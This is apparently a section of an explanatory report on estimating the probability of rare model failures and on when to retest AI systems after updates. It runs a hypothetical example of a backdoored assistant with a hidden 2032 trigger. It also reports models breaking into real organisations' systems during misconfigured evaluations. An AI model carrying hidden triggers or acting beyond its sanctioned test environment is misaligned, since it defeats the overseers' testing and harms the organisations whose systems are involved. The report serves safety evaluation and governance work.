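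The other two methods try to use this kind of reasoning. Quadratic logit decomposition takes the model's last internal vector for each of n inputs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b and counts the combinations that would produce the target. Suppose a failure needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, six or seven will have each unusual part, but almost certainly none will have both. Among the 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 will be failures, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million. This works only if a and b are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The remaining method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, but it did barely better than a constant guess.

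Importance sampling came out ahead, quadratic logit decomposition second. But this ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often gave zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they could fit only because they knew the true probabilities.

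Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. They also add a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It generates internal vectors, keeps those in which the target's score is closest to being the highest, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

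On the same test, importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate them. The staged method was closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat quadratic logit decomposition on two models and tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it usually overestimated. That tendency is an advantage in a safety check unless it causes so many false alarms that the estimate is useless. The staged method samples from a distribution fitted to internal vectors, and it badly underestimated some probabilities where the fit was poor in the tails.

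All these experiments differ greatly from the shop's problem. The models are tiny, the failure is a single token that a filter could block, and the inputs are mostly random strings of tokens. The methods based on the model's internals use only its last internal vector, so they could miss a trigger that operates in earlier layers.

### Reading the answer from the weights

ARC has since moved to simpler networks, for which it can prove results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions. The networks have random, untrained weights, and the task is to calculate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any input.

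The method tracks the distribution of the values in each layer. It starts with their averages and covariances, which fully describe a normal distribution, and adds corrections called higher-order cumulants for departures from one. At each layer it calculates how the weights and the nonlinear function change these numbers. Tracking more orders takes more computation and gives a smaller error if the network is wide enough. For a network with n units per layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. The best version of the new method needs time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear functions.

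The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear function with a threshold, so that the output was 1 only for unusually high values. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error under 30%. For probabilities that small, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero. The method remained more accurate than all the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

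The method has limits even for random networks. The version that tracked four orders did worse than sampling in networks 256 units wide with eight layers. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current software often takes longer to run than sampling. Above all, the method doesn't yet work for trained networks. Training can make particular high-order departures from a normal distribution important, and there are far too many of these to track unless something indicates which ones matter.

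ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC described the usual definition as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. That assumption fails for the assistant with the 2032 trigger. His example uses the whole numbers up to 2^30, which score +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimated average of 0.04 for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate starts from a total of zero, because there is no known reason for either sign to be more common, and adds only the scores of the 1,000 checked numbers. The estimated average is then 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

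For a trained model, the estimate would have to start from an explanation of the model's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability of 10^−18 is too small to measure by sampling, but a few million samples are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. ARC expects real explanations to be much more complicated, possibly as large as the network itself and unreadable to people. An algorithm would use them to calculate the estimate.

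The plan is to build this explanation during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. One reason to build it during training is that analyzing only the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid a trigger this way, examining them would be no better than testing the model.

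Much of ARC's plan is still missing, so it cannot yet replace testing for the furniture shop. According to the researcher, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and pass it to an estimator. It has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down as a formula. The plan also needs a precise definition of the behaviour to avoid.

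### Questions that AISI lists as open

Low-probability estimation is on the research agenda of AISI, whose Alignment Project helped fund the work on random networks. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* asks for new methods for Wu and Hilton's test, and the staged method is one response. *Probabilistic Methods* also asks whether such methods could use information in the model itself to help construct contexts in which the model would behave maliciously. For the assistant with the 2032 trigger, this would mean producing a text that sets off the trigger. The developer could then use that text in a test or in further training.

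AISI also asks how quickly models lose safety constraints as fine-tuning continues, and whether a mathematical upper bound on that rate is possible. Chen, Wei and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of this kind for models with noise in their weights, but real fine-tuning changes the weights too much for the bound to be useful. A bound that held for realistic changes to the weights would let the shop apply the original model's safety result to its fine-tuned version. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

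AISI also asks whether a model that checks its own output has a provably larger set of safe inputs, and whether PAC-Bayes theory or a similar method could bound the remaining probability of a jailbreak. It asks how much extra data or how large a change to the weights would provably rule out an attack discovered after release, without retraining the model from scratch. It also asks for a bound on how many malicious examples an attacker must put into a prompt to reach a given error rate.

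If a method guarantees good behaviour in all but a small share ε of cases during training, the error rate may still rise once the system is in use, because the cases may be different. AISI asks how to keep the rate at ε and how to restrict what the system can do in the cases that still go wrong.

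## Rules for retesting after a change

The furniture shop can't prove that a test result will still hold after every change to its assistant, so it needs a rule for when to test again. Retesting after every small edit would be expensive, but the shop needs to catch problems before customers complain. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and vehicles face the same decision, and they differ in what they count as a change.

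### Design spaces in drug manufacturing

Changing the speed of a mixer in a drug factory may also change the tablets. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), a manufacturer can ask its regulator to approve a design space, which is a set of combinations of materials and process conditions that the manufacturer has shown to give assurance of quality. Moving within the approved design space does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally starts a new approval process.

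An example in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* has a design space for blending powder of 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for 15 to 25 minutes. A factory that blends at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes could switch to 12 revolutions per minute for 24 minutes without a new approval, but it would need one to switch to 22 revolutions per minute.

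Under Q8, a manufacturer can't create a design space just by combining ranges that it found by varying one condition at a time. Suppose the quality of a blend depends on the total number of revolutions. Varying the speed from 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes, and then the time from 15 to 25 minutes at 15 revolutions per minute, covers totals from 200 to 400. But the combined ranges also allow 10 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, which makes 150, and 20 for 25 minutes, which makes 500. Similarly, testing fine-tuning and a higher temperature separately would miss the failure of the assistant that was safe with either but not with both.

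The manufacturer also has to state which conditions it never varied. If it developed the design space on small equipment, it must justify applying that space to full production. The shop would similarly need a reason to believe that test results from light traffic hold under heavy traffic. However, the manufacturer doesn't have to find the edge of failure, so a factory can operate in an approved design space without knowing how close it is to that edge.

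The shop could define its own design space, such as one set of weights, three system prompts and five certified temperatures. Employees could then switch between these settings without retesting. But the shop can't control what customers type the way a factory controls the conditions in its design space. It can only assume a distribution for their questions and check from time to time whether that distribution still fits.

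### Driving conditions and planned updates

Vehicle makers also face conditions they don't control. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, for which its maker designed the driving system. If the domain excludes heavy rain, the vehicle must hand over to a driver or come to a safe stop when it begins to rain heavily. The shop could likewise have its assistant pass questions about electrical work to an employee. This works only if the software detects that it has left its domain, and rain is easier to detect than a hidden trigger in a conversation. The maker also can't tell from the domain alone whether the vehicle needs new tests after a software update.

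Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can include a plan for future updates in their application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. After the FDA reviews the plan with the application, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

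A design space requires the tests before anyone makes a change. A change control plan can require them afterwards, which suits fine-tuning because the shop can't test weights it hasn't trained yet. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new support conversations, provided that each version passes a test before customers use it.

The plan also needs to account for how many versions will be tested. If the pass mark is 299 safe replies, a version with a risk just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the shop produced twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 46%. Requiring 546 safe replies from each version would keep that chance below 5%.

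*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, retraining a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But planned retraining can still make a system less safe, so the plan needs to set a safety threshold that the retrained system must meet, as well as describe the change.

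The paper argues that the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe the training recipe, because one checkpoint's accuracy doesn't describe the next version. It proposes a recipe card with an upper bound on how often the recipe's runs fail. An auditor can challenge the card with only a few runs. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of three or more failures in five runs would be about 0.1%, so that result would be strong evidence against a 5% bound. Five successful runs would be much weaker evidence that the card is right.

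The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a system's behaviour may shift after an unplanned change. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning reduced the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Whether even a shift this large requires a new conformity assessment remains a legal question.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

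General-purpose models, such as the language model behind the shop's assistant, come under separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this should happen only in exceptional circumstances. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. In that case, the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

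The Commission uses the computation as a proxy. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Small updates can change safety a great deal without coming near the threshold. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 7B answered 85% of the harmful requests in Peng and colleagues' tests. Meta had trained the model on about two trillion tokens. Computation for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold of a third of the original computation corresponds to about 670 billion tokens. If each example had 200 tokens and was used five times, the additional training used 10,000 tokens, about 67 million times fewer than the threshold. Llama 2 7B is slightly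 too small to meet the Commission's indicative definition of a general-purpose model, but the ratio would be the same for the 70-billion-parameter version, which does meet it.

The rule can also err in the other direction, since a company could use a huge amount of computation to teach a model another language without making it less safe. Despite both kinds of error, the threshold can still serve its main purpose, which is deciding who has to write documentation. But a company that stays below it still doesn't know whether its assistant needs a new safety test.

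The threshold doesn't determine when the original developer should retest either. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that it applies only to other companies. Further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, so it never legally creates a new model, however much the behaviour changes. The developer must still keep its documentation current and evaluate any models with systemic risk. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

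### Developers' triggers and the settings they report

Frontier developers also test their models under voluntary safety frameworks. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that most governance frameworks do not clearly specify which changes after release require a new evaluation. Of the nine developers whose public documents they examined, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, six documented a substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but only two marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The clearest public trigger for a retest is therefore the launch of a new model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review of 13 developers and hosting companies, also found no consistent public account of when a change in behaviour leads to a retest. Developers may retest more often than their public documents show.

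Changes between launches can be large. DeepSeek's service kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. If the shop had tested the assistant under that name at the start, by the end its results would have applied to a model the service no longer used.

If the developer offers a fixed version, an operator can avoid this problem by requesting it, but must then find out whether the published safety results apply to that version. System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, often leave this unclear. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from the card which dated version produced the results. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro also names a model family instead of a fixed version.

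Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 comes closer, because it states that the evaluations used the final released version. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest result is a cautious way to estimate the worst the model could do, but it doesn't measure the risk at any one setting customers use.

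Even an exact version name identifies only part of a setting. To compare its assistant with the tested one, the shop would also need the test's system prompt, sampling options, tools and safeguards. The same model can also run differently depending on which company hosts it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't use. Together AI discloses the number format in which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not.

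None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in the safety report. Such verification is possible at least for the packaged model. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from its files, so a tester who recorded the code can later check that the files haven't changed. Contracts are another obstacle, because six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses on competing products that could cover it.

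A report can also state a setting that differs from the real one. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Even a detailed report based on the test plan would have been wrong about the conditions in which the models were operating. Testers should therefore record the settings from the running system and check the important ones directly, for example by trying to reach an outside website from a test environment meant to be isolated.

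### Size of change or measured behaviour

Rules based on the size of a change are easy to apply. A company can estimate the computation for a fine-tuning run without choosing a benchmark or a judge, so it knows its duties before the run starts. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the computation that companies report.

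A rule based on the size of a change also misses changes that use no training computation, such as a new system prompt. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of xAI's Grok, where an unauthorised change to the system prompt caused it to make false claims of a "white genocide". The paper recommends repeating behavioural tests after any update to the prompt or its deployment context. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could exploit this gap by changing a system's behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then arguing that it had made no substantial modification.

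Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues examined the alternative in a study for the Commission's research service, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025). One of their approaches compares the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, and the other uses proxies such as computation and data. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple statistic for comparing outcomes. If g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as an answer or a refusal, the drift between two versions is

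D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)).

If the outcome is the judge's label, safe or unsafe, the average risk can't change by more than D. Suppose the shop stored 3,000 randomly chosen questions with their labels, and no label changes after an update. Then, with 95% confidence, D is at most 0.1%, so the risk has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points. This comparison needs as many new replies as an ordinary test of the new version, but it also shows which of the stored questions changed outcome.

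Random sampling complicates this comparison. If the assistant refuses a question 90% of the time, two replies from the same version will differ in whether they refuse 18% of the time. The shop should therefore measure how much the old version's replies vary before attributing a difference to the update. It also needs an absolute limit on risk, because twelve updates could each add 0.1 percentage points, staying within a per-update limit of 0.2, but together add 1.2 points.

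Behavioural rules also depend on what the test measures. Ferrara tested compressed versions of several open models for *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026). They still passed standard checks on refusals and multiple-choice tests for bias, but produced stereotypes in about 24% to 27% of their answers to open-ended questions. The rate varied little with the level of compression, so it is weak evidence that compression caused the stereotypes, but better evidence that the standard checks missed them. A retesting rule based only on those checks would not have triggered an investigation. Abraham and Bucknall warn that developers may also optimise for a fixed test while behaviour it doesn't cover drifts, and suggest rotating the tests. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests from a shifted distribution as well as on the stored set, because models, tools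 and policies change repeatedly.

Abraham and Bucknall propose combining the two kinds of rule. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the available tools would require disclosure, whatever its effect. A measured drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. The thresholds they give are only illustrative, since choosing thresholds means deciding which behaviours matter most.

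The shop could adapt this by running at least a short test after every change outside its tested settings, including changes the developer makes. A short test can miss a rare failure, so the shop should run the full test after getting new weights or new tools, even if the short one finds nothing. After a small edit to the system prompt, the short test might be enough if the assistant only recommends furniture, but not if it also advises customers on mounting shelves above a child's bed.
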